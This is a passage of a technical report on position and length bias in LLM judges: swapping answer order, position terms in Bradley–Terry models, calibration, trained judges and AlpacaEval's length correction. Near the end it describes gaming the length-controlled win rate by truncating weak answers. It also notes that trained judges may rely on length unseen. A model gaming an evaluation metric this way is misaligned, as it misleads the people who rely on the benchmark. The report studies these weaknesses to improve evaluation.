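| Zhang and colleagues | 1,000 pairs of news summaries | One letter: A, B or C for a tie | Claude Haiku 4.5: second slot in both orders on 794 pairs, first slot on 1 |

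Better training can't fully explain Soumik's low scores, because Norman and colleagues tested the same five models. They report a score of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, equivalent to 0.25 on Soumik's scale. The handling of ties may have inflated that score, but swapping the answers changed 12.2% of the model's verdicts, while re-running changed at most 1.2%.

The more likely reason is that Soumik used identical answers and allowed ties, so a judge that detected the match could declare a tie instead of choosing a position. His test provides little evidence about pairs that are close in quality but worded differently, which are common when the systems being ranked perform similarly. He also used only 50 pairs, so 0.04 is a net difference of two verdicts.

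#### Claude Haiku 4.5 on two tasks

The difference between the two results for Claude Haiku 4.5 is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues took their summaries from SummEval, where 16 systems each summarised the same 100 news articles. Out of 1,000 pairs, the judge chose the second slot in both orders on 793 more pairs than it chose the first slot in both. That is a net preference of about 0.79, or roughly 0.40 on the scale that Norman and colleagues use. They report about a tenth of that for the same model.

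MT-Bench answers may differ more in quality than two summaries of the same article, which would hide the bias, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues estimate a position term of −2.35, which in their version of the formula shifts the log-odds by twice that amount. On the scale used earlier in this report, β is −4.7, so the second slot multiplies an answer's odds by about 110. With a bias that strong, the typical MT-Bench pair would need a quality gap of about 6.7, or odds of about 800 to 1, to bring the flip rate down to the observed 12.3%. Few pairs of answers differ that much, so the bias was probably much weaker on MT-Bench.

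The difference could come from the task or from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues allowed only a single letter as output, so the judge couldn't write about the summaries before deciding. Norman and colleagues' records include some written reasoning with each verdict. Explaining the choice might have weakened the position bias, but it doesn't always. Shi and colleagues required their judges to give reasons, and Claude 3 Haiku, an older model in the same line, still heavily favoured the second slot on DevBench.

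GPT-4o-mini also preferred the second slot in the summary test, though less strongly. It chose the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first on 27. DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no preference for either slot, so neither the summaries nor the one-letter prompt produces a strong bias in every model. Separating the effects of task and prompt would require running the same judge on both sets of pairs with both prompts.

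### How answer order could affect a verdict

A language model processes the question, the two answers and the instructions as one sequence of tokens, then generates its verdict one token at a time. Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for why answer order matters, one based on how the model processes the sequence and the other on the letter it has to output at the end.

#### Attention and position encoding

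In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Ziqi Wang, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024) trace position bias to two parts of the model's design, causal attention and position encoding.

Attention is how a model combines information from different parts of a text. For each token, the model calculates how relevant other tokens are, turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information at those tokens. In causal attention, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first answer without information about the second, but can use the first when processing the second. Swapping the answers changes the model's internal representation of each. The first answer also feeds into every later token, including those of the second answer, which gives it more ways to affect the verdict.

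Position encoding represents where each token is in the text. Many models use rotary encoding, which makes the relevance score between two tokens depend on the distance between them and tends to lower it as the distance grows. The verdict comes after both answers, so the second answer is closer to it. If the two answers would otherwise have equal relevance scores, but the extra distance lowers the first one's by 0.2, the attention weights become 45% for the first answer and 55% for the second.

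A judge can pay more attention to an answer without preferring it, because the extra attention can also expose its mistakes. Causal attention can also favour the earlier answer while distance favours the later one, which could explain why some judges prefer the first slot and others the second. The theory therefore doesn't predict which slot a particular judge will prefer.

Ziqi Wang and colleagues tested their account by changing how the model processes the answers. They let the answers draw on each other and replaced the order in the prompt with one based on the model's attention scores, so the original order no longer affected the result. Shi and colleagues note that such methods work but need access to the model's internals, which companies do not provide for many leading models.

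This shows that order affects the verdict through attention and position encoding. It doesn't show why a judge favours one position, because a model can't favour a position it has no information about. Which position it favours, and how strongly, may depend on what the model learned in training.

#### A preference for the letter

The second explanation is that the model favours one of the labels. When a judge has to write "A" or "B", it may give one letter a higher probability regardless of the answers, perhaps because that letter was more often correct in its training data. In most tests the first answer is labelled A and the second B, even after the answers are swapped, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first slot.

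An experimenter can separate a preference for position from a preference for a label by varying the order and the labels independently. Suppose a judge sees two equally good answers and picks the first 71% of the time when it is called A, but 57% of the time when it is called B. The log-odds are 0.9 and 0.3. Half their sum, 0.6, is the preference for the first position, and half their difference, 0.3, is the preference for the letter A.

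Lianmin Zheng and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in 2023 by renaming the two assistants in the prompt. Claude v1's preference changed, and they concluded that it favoured the name "Assistant A". Chujie Zheng, Hao Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. When they removed the letters from multiple-choice options, much of the models' bias went away, and they attributed most of it to a preference for particular letters. Those were exam-style questions, though, with options much shorter than the answers a judge compares. Soumik cites *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark in which eight of nine judges always answered "A" on pairwise tasks, which could reflect a preference for either the letter or the slot.

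Shi and colleagues' results suggest that neither explanation is complete in its simplest form. A fixed preference for one letter would make a judge lean the same way on every task, but GPT-4 and Gemma 3n, a small Google model, both changed direction between MT-Bench and DevBench. If distance were the main cause, longer answers should have made the bias noticeably stronger, because they put the first answer further from the verdict, but Shi and colleagues found almost no link between length and bias. That finding is only correlational, and a stricter test would lengthen the same answers without changing their quality.

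The size of the quality gap can't show whether a judge favours an answer's position or its label either. Under both explanations, one side gets a roughly constant advantage, so the bias should matter most when the answers are close. The summary test by Zhang and colleagues can't separate them because the second summary was always called Assistant B and was also closer to the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been favouring the position, the letter or both. Running the same pairs with the labels swapped would show which.

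## What showing each pair in both orders corrects

An evaluator can correct for position bias without knowing its cause. Showing a pair in both orders usually swaps the answers' slots and letters, so a preference for the first slot or the letter A helps each answer once. Three common procedures rely on this, and they differ in how many judgements they require and how they handle conflicting verdicts.

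### Three procedures

Showing each pair once, in a randomly chosen order, requires the fewest judgements. As with human raters, this stops the bias from systematically helping one system, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

In swap-and-average, the evaluator calls the judge twice per pair, once in each order, and averages the two preferences for the same answer. If answer A has a 96% chance of winning in the first slot and 23% in the second, its average preference is about 60%. When the judge returns only a verdict, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

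Swap-and-tie also calls the judge twice. The evaluator keeps the verdict if the same answer wins in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. If the judge cannot declare ties and each recorded tie counts as half a win, the result is the same as with swap-and-average. The procedures differ when the judge prefers A in one order and declares a tie in the other. Averaging gives A three quarters of a win, while swap-and-tie gives it half.

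Showing each pair in both orders requires many more calls to the LLM judge on a large benchmark. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 80 prompts takes 3,600 calls in one order and 7,200 in both.

### Agreement with people on two benchmarks

Soumik tested swap-and-tie with five judges on a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs and on 200 pairs from LLMBar. For each MT-Bench pair, people had chosen an answer or called a tie. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the reference label, so a tie was correct only where the reference was also a tie.

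| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap-and-tie | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap-and-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

On MT-Bench, agreement rose for every judge, but only the 4.7-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons in the study. On LLMBar, agreement fell for every judge, and the drops for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B remained significant after the correction.

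#### Why ties helped on MT-Bench

Human raters called a tie on 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs, or 24%. When shown each pair in one order, four of the five LLM judges called ties on only 3% to 4% of pairs, so they missed most of the human ties. Showing each pair in both orders increased the number of ties, from 17 to 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave the judges more chances to match a human tie.

Adding ties at random would have lowered agreement, because only about a quarter of the added ties would have matched a human tie, while nearly two thirds of the verdicts they replaced were correct. Agreement rose because the pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order were often pairs that people also found equal. For GPT-4o, swapping corrected 39 wrong verdicts but made 30 correct ones wrong.

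The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is less clear. Its verdicts changed between correct and wrong on 43 pairs, but it had only 34 more ties than before, so some of the changes must have come from running the judge again.

#### Why ties hurt on LLMBar

LLMBar has no ties, so every tie that the procedure recorded counted as an error. This rule alone could explain the losses. Suppose that GPT-4o never calls a tie itself and is equally accurate in both orders. When its two verdicts on a pair conflict, exactly one is correct. A single order therefore gets half of these pairs right, while swap-and-tie gets none right because it records them all as ties. The expected loss is half the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts, so GPT-4o's loss of 11.1 points would correspond to conflicts on about 22% of pairs.

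If each tie counted as half correct, GPT-4o's score would return to 73.4% and the loss would disappear. Soumik rejects half credit because it would inflate agreement and because systems that use a judge need a definite verdict. But such a system could break each tie with a coin toss and be right half the time, as often as a single call is on those pairs. On this account, the swap requires an extra call but doesn't reduce accuracy.

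Showing each pair in both orders also helps identify which verdicts are more reliable. GPT-4o would be right on about 80% of the pairs where its two verdicts agreed, compared with 73.4% overall. An evaluator could accept those verdicts and send the other 22% of pairs to a stronger judge or a person. Soumik advises against swapping on benchmarks like LLMBar because it discards correct verdicts on clear-cut cases. But GPT-4o's verdict on the discarded pairs changes with the order, so they are not clear-cut for the model, even if they may be for the people who built the benchmark.

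Both benchmarks' scores depend heavily on whether the number of recorded ties fits the reference labels, so neither measures how much bias the swap removed.

### Why averaging weakens the signal

Swap-and-average stops a judge from favouring one slot overall, but Liu and colleagues show that it also makes the judge look less able to tell good answers from bad ones. Their argument adds judge sensitivity, γ, to the Bradley–Terry model with an order term. Sensitivity is how strongly a judge's choices respond to a given difference in quality. If answer A is better than answer B by x, A wins with probability σ(γx + β) in the first slot and σ(γx − β) in the second. The average of the two is

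m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)].

When the answers are equally good, x is 0 and the two probabilities are σ(β) and σ(−β). These add up to 1, so averaging them gives one half for any β, which removes the judge's bias towards one slot.

Liu and colleagues then ask how quickly the average moves away from one half as A gets better. The net first-slot preference D is the difference between σ(β) and σ(−β), which also equals tanh(β/2). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, they must be (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. The slope of the logistic function at a probability p is p(1 − p), and this product is the same for both:

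(1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2 = (1 − D²)/4.

So each curve, and therefore their average, rises at a rate of γ(1 − D²)/4. To express this in log-odds, we divide by the average multiplied by one minus the average, which is ¼ at equal quality. The slope becomes

γ(1 − D²).

A judge without position bias would have a sensitivity of γ. Because the net preference D is squared, a preference for the second slot weakens the signal as much as an equal preference for the first. A net preference of 0.2 leaves 96% of the judge's sensitivity, 0.5 leaves 75%, and 0.8 leaves 36%. The large position term described in the previous section implies that Claude Haiku 4.5 would keep less than 4% of its sensitivity on news summaries.

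Suppose a judge picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, so D is 0.8 and β is 2.2. Suppose also that, without position bias, it would prefer the better answer in some pair 73% of the time, a log-odds of 1. With the bias, the better answer wins 96% of the time when shown first and 23% when shown second. Averaged over both orders, it wins about 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.39.

The signal shrinks because the bias limits how much quality can change an answer's chance of winning. In the first slot, the better answer's chance starts at 90%, so it can rise by at most 10 points, and here it rises by 6. In the second slot, it rises by 13 points, from 10% to 23%. Without the bias, it would rise by 23 points, from 50% to 73%.

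The factor 1 − D² is exact only for nearly equal answers, but Liu and colleagues prove that averaging flattens the log-odds at every quality gap. The same applies to swap-and-tie when the judge must choose a winner and a recorded tie counts as half a win.

#### What the second call buys

The same formula shows how much statistical information two calls give about the quality gap between two nearly equal answers, compared with two calls to an equally sensitive judge with no position bias. If each call uses an unrecorded random order, the calls give (1 − D²)² as much information, or 13% when D is 0.8. Judging the pair in both orders gives 1 − D², or 36%, as does recording the random orders and including a known β in the model.

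For a strongly biased judge, recording the order matters as much as swapping, and neither recovers everything. At 36%, an evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to reach the same precision. When D is 0.2, the figures are 92% and 96%, so the choice hardly matters. Judging each pair only once can also cover twice as many prompts for the same money. If the judge's bias is stable and well measured, randomizing the order and recording which response appeared in which slot may be the better use of a fixed budget.

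### Evidence from 65,208 judgements

Liu and colleagues tested their result on 65,208 judgements that another team had released, from four datasets with 10 to 20 judges each. On one dataset, they used 594 of the 990 questions to estimate the systems' scores and each judge's position bias. They then used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity, both with and without the position term.

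Sensitivity estimates with and without the position term could be compared for 15 of the 18 judges. Sensitivity was higher with the term for 14 of them, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The ratio between the two estimates closely followed 1 − D², with a typical discrepancy of about 1.5%.

Averaging both orders (swap-and-average) did not restore full sensitivity either. The loss was small for most of the 15 judges, and the median judge had 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity. The loss was largest for Llama 4 Scout, which had 54%, and Gemma 3n, which had 71%.

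The close match shows that the formula describes what happens when an analyst leaves out the position term. It cannot show that the adjusted sensitivities are correct, because nobody knows a real judge's true sensitivity. Liu and colleagues recovered the known sensitivity well in simulations, but they had generated the simulated verdicts from a model much like the one they fitted.

#### Better predictions of whom?

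Adding a position term to the model reduced its log loss by 14% to 23% on data it had not seen. Log loss rises as the model gives a lower probability to the actual outcome, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693. On MT-Bench, the loss fell from 0.521 to 0.437.

These figures measure how well the model predicts the judges' own verdicts when the order of the answers is one of its inputs. A position term improves such predictions whenever the judges have a position bias, so the reduction in loss doesn't mean that the rankings improved by a similar amount. A second test on MT-Bench used the systems' scores to predict human votes, and the loss fell only from 0.569 to 0.560, or about 1.5%.

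Adding the position term moved GPT-4 from second to first in the MT-Bench ranking, ahead of Anthropic's claude-v1, and left the other four systems in the same order. The new ranking exactly matched one that Liu and colleagues built from 1,689 human votes. The model without the term ignored the order of the answers altogether, so the result is stronger evidence for recording that order than against swap-and-average.

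### When the weakening matters

A judge with a strong position bias will look insensitive even if it responds well to quality. This can mislead an evaluator who pools several judges, because some methods give more weight to judges with higher estimated sensitivity and others drop the least sensitive ones. Adding the position term changed which judges were in the bottom three on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, for example, Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges.

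Giving such a judge full weight would still be wrong, because at D = 0.8 each pair judged in both orders carries only 36% as much information when the answers are close in quality. A model that includes β accounts for this. It predicts that the judge will usually pick the first slot, so those picks change its estimates little. Some judges also remain poor after the adjustment. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, and its adjusted sensitivity was zero.

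Averaging over the two orders also pulls win rates towards 50%. Two judges with the same sensitivity but different position biases could give win rates of 73% and 60% for the same pair of systems. Comparing win rates from different judges can therefore be misleading, even if every pair was shown in both orders.

Averaging the two orders still shows which of two answers a single judge prefers, because in this model the averaged preference for an answer is above one half whenever that answer is better and below one half whenever it is worse. A full ranking also keeps its order if one judge compares every pair of systems equally often and has a constant position bias. Because the averaged preference is weaker, however, the evaluator needs more pairs to be confident of its direction.

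### Modelling the order instead of swapping

*DIAL* describes a method that gives each judge its own scores for the systems and its own position term. It also identifies a problem with fitting a Bradley–Terry model to averaged preferences. The model requires the log-odds of preferring A to B and B to C to sum to the log-odds of preferring A to C, but this no longer holds after averaging.

Suppose the judge with D = 0.8 compares three answers, with A ahead of B by 1 and B ahead of C by 1. After averaging over both orders, the log-odds are 0.39 for A against B and 0.39 for B against C. A Bradley–Terry model would add these to get 0.78 for A against C, or a 69% chance of winning, but the averaged preference is 72%, with log-odds of 0.93. No set of three scores can reproduce all three results, so the fitted scores depend partly on which pairs the evaluator compared.

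An evaluator doesn't need to show every pair twice to separate quality from position. The researchers prove that it is enough for the comparisons to link all the systems and to include a suitable loop. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding up the log-odds of the first answer winning gives

(s_A − s_B + β) + (s_B − s_C + β) + (s_C − s_A + β) = 3β.

When comparisons form a loop, with each answer appearing once in the first slot and once in the second, adding up the results cancels the quality terms and leaves the position terms. A pair shown in both orders is the shortest possible loop, with only two comparisons. If every system is compared with the same reference answer, and that answer always comes second, there is no loop, so a preference for the first slot can't be distinguished from a weak reference answer.

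To test the method, the researchers collected more than 410,000 judgements from 21 LLM judges, showing each pair in both orders. They then took five judges with strong position effects and kept their judgements mostly in one order, with only 5% of comparisons swapped. In a harder version, they added eight artificial judges that chose only by position. The statistical model's predictions of human votes became much worse when it left out presentation order, but stayed stable when it included a position term for each judge.

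This was a severe test, because few careful evaluators would show 95% of pairs in one order. The method therefore seems most useful for data already collected without swapping, as long as the order of the answers was recorded.

Both *DIAL* and Liu and colleagues' model give each judge a single position term for a whole dataset. Some judges favour the first position on some tasks and the second on others, as GPT-4 did in the previous section, and a single term would then average two opposite biases. Swapping avoids this because it balances each pair separately. An evaluator who has verdicts from both orders can also leave them uncombined and fit a different β for each kind of task, without making more calls.

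### Instructions, reasoning and calibration

Telling the judge to ignore the order, length and labels of the answers takes less compute than judging each pair twice. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this instruction by measuring how well each judge agreed with itself when the answers changed places or letters. It used kappa, a score that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Averaged over three benchmarks, the instruction lowered kappa for five of six models. ChatGPT's fell from 0.41 to 0.35 and Qwen-14B's from 0.29 to 0.16. Only Llama 3.1 8B improved, by about 0.01.

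#### Reasoning before the verdict

Soumik tested a prompt that required the judge to analyse both answers step by step before choosing. This method takes only one call, although the judge writes more. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar. The other four judges gained at most 2 points on MT-Bench and at most 4 on LLMBar.

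Claude Sonnet 4 may have gained so much because it called fewer ties. On MT-Bench, the reasoning prompt reduced its ties from 98 to 14. If it also called fewer ties on LLMBar, where every tie is an error, this alone would have raised its score.

Soumik also combined the reasoning prompt with a scoring rubric and swap-and-tie. This produced the highest agreement on MT-Bench, 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a tenth of a US cent per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% at about 15 times the price. On LLMBar, the same combination lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 66.5% to 53.5%, again with ties counted as errors.

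He suggests that the combined prompt makes verdicts more consistent when the answers change places, because Claude Sonnet 4 had 131 ties with plain swapping and 50 with the combination. But most of that difference existed before any swapping. When the answers were shown in only one order, Claude called 98 ties with the simple prompt and 14 with the reasoning prompt, so swapping added 33 ties in the first case and about 36 in the second (the combined prompt also included the rubric, so the comparison isn't exact). Three of the other judges had more ties with the combination than with plain swapping, and GPT-4o had 83 both times. Reasoning seems to have improved some verdicts without making them much less dependent on order.

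#### Calibrating the probabilities

Li and colleagues' own method corrects the probability that a judge gives to the letter A. They obtain this probability for three versions of each pair in a calibration set: the original prompt, one with the answers' positions swapped but their letters kept, and one with both swapped. They then look for a function that corrects the probabilities. The corrected probability of A should be the same in the first two versions. In the third, "A" refers to the other answer, so its corrected probability and that for the original prompt should add up to 1.

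Two further conditions stop the search from finding a useless solution. The corrected probabilities must stay in the same order as the originals. The method also penalises functions that turn every probability into 50%, because the results would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't measure quality. The method needs no correct answers.

Calibration helped weaker judges more than strong ones. Average kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.39 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.41 to 0.46 for ChatGPT, but only from 0.781 to 0.785 for GPT-4o, which was already consistent. For Llama 3 8B, Qwen-14B and ChatGPT, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.6 points, depending on the benchmark.

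Once the function is ready, each new pair needs only one call, so the method can cost much less than swapping. Li and colleagues report that calibrating on a tenth of the test data gave ChatGPT more than 85% of the improvement it got from calibrating on all of it. But the evaluator needs the judge's probabilities, which some providers don't supply. The method also applies the same function to every pair, so it can't correct a bias that favours the first slot on some questions and the second on others.

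One objection to swap-and-tie, which records a tie when the two orders produce different winners, is that it may discard useful information. It does when the judge gives probabilities. For example, if a judge prefers A with 95% probability in one order and 45% in the other, swap-and-tie records a tie, although the average is 70% for A. If the judge names only a winner, the two verdicts conflict and there is no further information to lose.

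### Judges trained to be consistent

Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders. *J1* (2025) describes judges built from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In training, the judge writes out its reasoning and a verdict. It receives a reward of 1 if it chooses the correct answer in both orders and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely.

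Rewarding a judge only when it picks the correct answer in both orders removes any incentive to guess by position. If each correct verdict were rewarded separately, always choosing the first answer would succeed half the time. When both verdicts must be correct, that strategy never succeeds, because the first answer is wrong in one of the two orders. Choosing at random in each order succeeds a quarter of the time.

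The rule still rewards guesses based on features of the answers, such as length. Suppose the judge can't tell which answer is correct but always picks the longer one. If the longer answer is correct half the time, the judge earns the reward on half the pairs, twice as often as it would by choosing at random. A judge trained this way could therefore become very consistent while relying on length or formatting, especially if the correct answers in its training data tend to be longer, and its flip rate would not reveal that reliance.

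Training moves the extra work from evaluation to development, and the finished judge needs only one call per pair. *DIAL* cites two 2026 papers that also reduce bias through training; one introduces a judge called FairJudge. An evaluator should still test a trained judge on new kinds of questions by showing each pair in both orders.

### Scoring each answer separately

A judge that sees only one answer at a time cannot favour the first of two. Scoring ten answers this way also takes only ten calls, instead of the 90 needed to compare every pair in both orders. But the judge may still have to choose a score from a list, and the order of that list can affect which score it chooses.

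Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six judges a list of five scores, each with a description. They rotated the list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B's choices were close to even.

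When every answer is scored with the same list, a bias towards scores in certain positions on that list doesn't directly favour one answer, as a slot bias does in a pairwise comparison, but it can still change which answer ranks first. Across the judges and datasets that Xu and colleagues examined, reordering the scores changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may have been between answers with almost identical scores, which a small shift can reorder.

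The remedy is similar to swapping a pair, but it averages over more than two orders. Averaging over ten orders gave a better correlation with human ratings than repeating one order ten times in 8 of 12 cases, mostly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%, so a full correction takes more than five orders and uses up part of the saving from separate scoring.

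#### Which method is easier to sway?

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how changes in style affect pairwise comparison and separate scoring of each answer from 1 to 7. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, and then judged the pair again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of cases with pairwise comparison and about 9% with separate scores.

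The pairwise results already combined both orders, so swapping had not prevented the bias, as we would expect when a bias comes from features of the answers themselves. The judges were four open-weight models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion, and the larger models were about as susceptible to the bias as the smaller ones.

The researchers also tested pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. The judges were told to consider only formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie. When they scored each answer separately, the judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When they compared the answers directly, the same judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, even though the prompt allowed ties.

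Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is more robust. Their formatting test supports this, because the correct verdict was known. The MT-Bench result is harder to interpret, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad, such as one that gives every answer a 5, will also have a low flip rate. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pairwise comparison matched human judgement better than separate scoring did, perhaps because it picks up small differences.

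The type of rewrite also made almost no difference on MT-Bench. Averaged over the four judges, the pairwise preference changed in 35.5% of cases when the rewrite added confidence, 35.2% when it added wordiness and 34.9% when it added flattery. Three unrelated style biases could happen to be equally strong, or many of these pairs may have been so close that almost any rewrite by a capable model would have changed the verdict. Rewriting the losing answers without adding any of the three styles would show how much of the 35% comes from the rewriting itself.

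## Longer answers: AlpacaEval and its length correction

Judging a pair in both orders does not reduce a preference for longer answers. This preference is well documented in AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares every model with the same baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily longer answers raised a model's score, and proposed a correction.

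### How longer answers raised the win rate

AlpacaEval began as a development tool for Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. It uses 805 instructions that resemble what visitors typed into Alpaca's public demo. The evaluated model and the baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo then receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, and the baseline scores 50% by definition.

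AlpacaEval's designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had also tended to prefer longer answers in the data they examined. This became a problem once AlpacaEval turned into a public leaderboard, because developers could lengthen their models' answers to score higher with the judge. People who mildly prefer fuller answers may not want answers lengthened for that reason.

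Dubois and colleagues measured the effect by asking models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while still giving all the necessary information. The baseline model's concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers, and its detailed answers won 64.3%.

### The length-controlled win rate

The correction starts with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

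P(model beats baseline) = σ[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / SD) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x].

The first term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference between the model's overall score and the baseline's, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The second term accounts for length. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and SD is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph has less effect than the one before. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge favours longer answers.

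The third term adjusts for differences between instructions. Here γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and the ψ values describe how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty. If the baseline is weak at coding, for example, other models will win more of the coding instructions, and these extra wins should not be counted as an effect of length.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the model has a 65% chance of winning. At two standard deviations the chance is 68%, and at three it is 69%.

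To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, calculate the probability for each instruction from the other two terms, and average the results. In the example, this gives 50%. The figure estimates what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It is still a prediction of the LLM judge's preferences, not people's. For a model whose answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, it is also an extrapolation, because few of the judged answers are as long as the baseline's.

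### What the correction changed

The table compares the two versions of the win rate for models told to be concise, given no extra instruction, or told to be detailed.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
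| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

Dubois and colleagues report that the correction reduced the spread across the three prompts, relative to the average, from 25% to 10%. It nearly eliminated the effect of the prompt for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12.1 points by switching from concise to detailed answers, compared with 15.2 before. The correction also raised Claude's average, which makes any given spread smaller relative to it. On the log-odds scale, where a point near the bottom counts for more, the effect of the prompt on Claude fell by about two fifths.

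The remaining difference is not necessarily bias, because a model told to be concise may leave out something useful, and its answers should then lose more often.

The correction also changed the rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral that Snorkel AI had trained on preference data wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

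Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human visitors' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. That is a large improvement for a correlation already so high, but the evidence for it is a little weak (p = 0.07). Visitors' votes may also depend partly on length, so closer agreement with them does not prove that the corrected ranking is free of length bias.

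#### An attack on the correction

A regression that adjusts scores upward for short answers can also raise the score of a model that gives bad ones. Suppose a developer keeps the few answers that clearly beat the baseline at about the same length and cuts all the others to a few characters. The model then wins when its answers match the baseline's length and loses when they are shorter, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

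When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of models that weren't gaming the metric. Every version of GPT-4 in their table scored at least 30% with its answers intact, so the attack would not have raised its score. However, the attack does show that the regression can't separate losses caused by an answer's shortness from losses caused by its poor quality.

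A simpler correction, which divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference, was harder to attack. The same attack gained 3.6 points under this correction and 8.5 under the regression. The simpler correction's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result can still be interpreted as a win rate.

### The benchmark since then

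Later researchers adopted the correction. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several methods for training models on preferences, evaluates its models on "AlpacaEval2", which it also calls "Length Controlled AlpacaEval". The correction is important when evaluating such models because training on preferences often makes answers longer (see "How biased comparisons change the models trained on them").

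AlpacaEval 2.0 was still in use in 2026, when Awuni and colleagues measured the gaps between its leading models. The median gap was about one point, much smaller than the 11.4 points that length control added to Claude 3 Opus's win rate in 2024. The baseline model dates from late 2023, and much stronger models now exist. If most of them beat it on nearly every instruction, their win rates will bunch near 100%, making it harder to tell which is best.

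### Wanted information and mere bulk

Length control compares answers as if they were equally long, but a reader may prefer the longer one because it contains more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from content by dividing an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how much of the answer one could not predict from the question.

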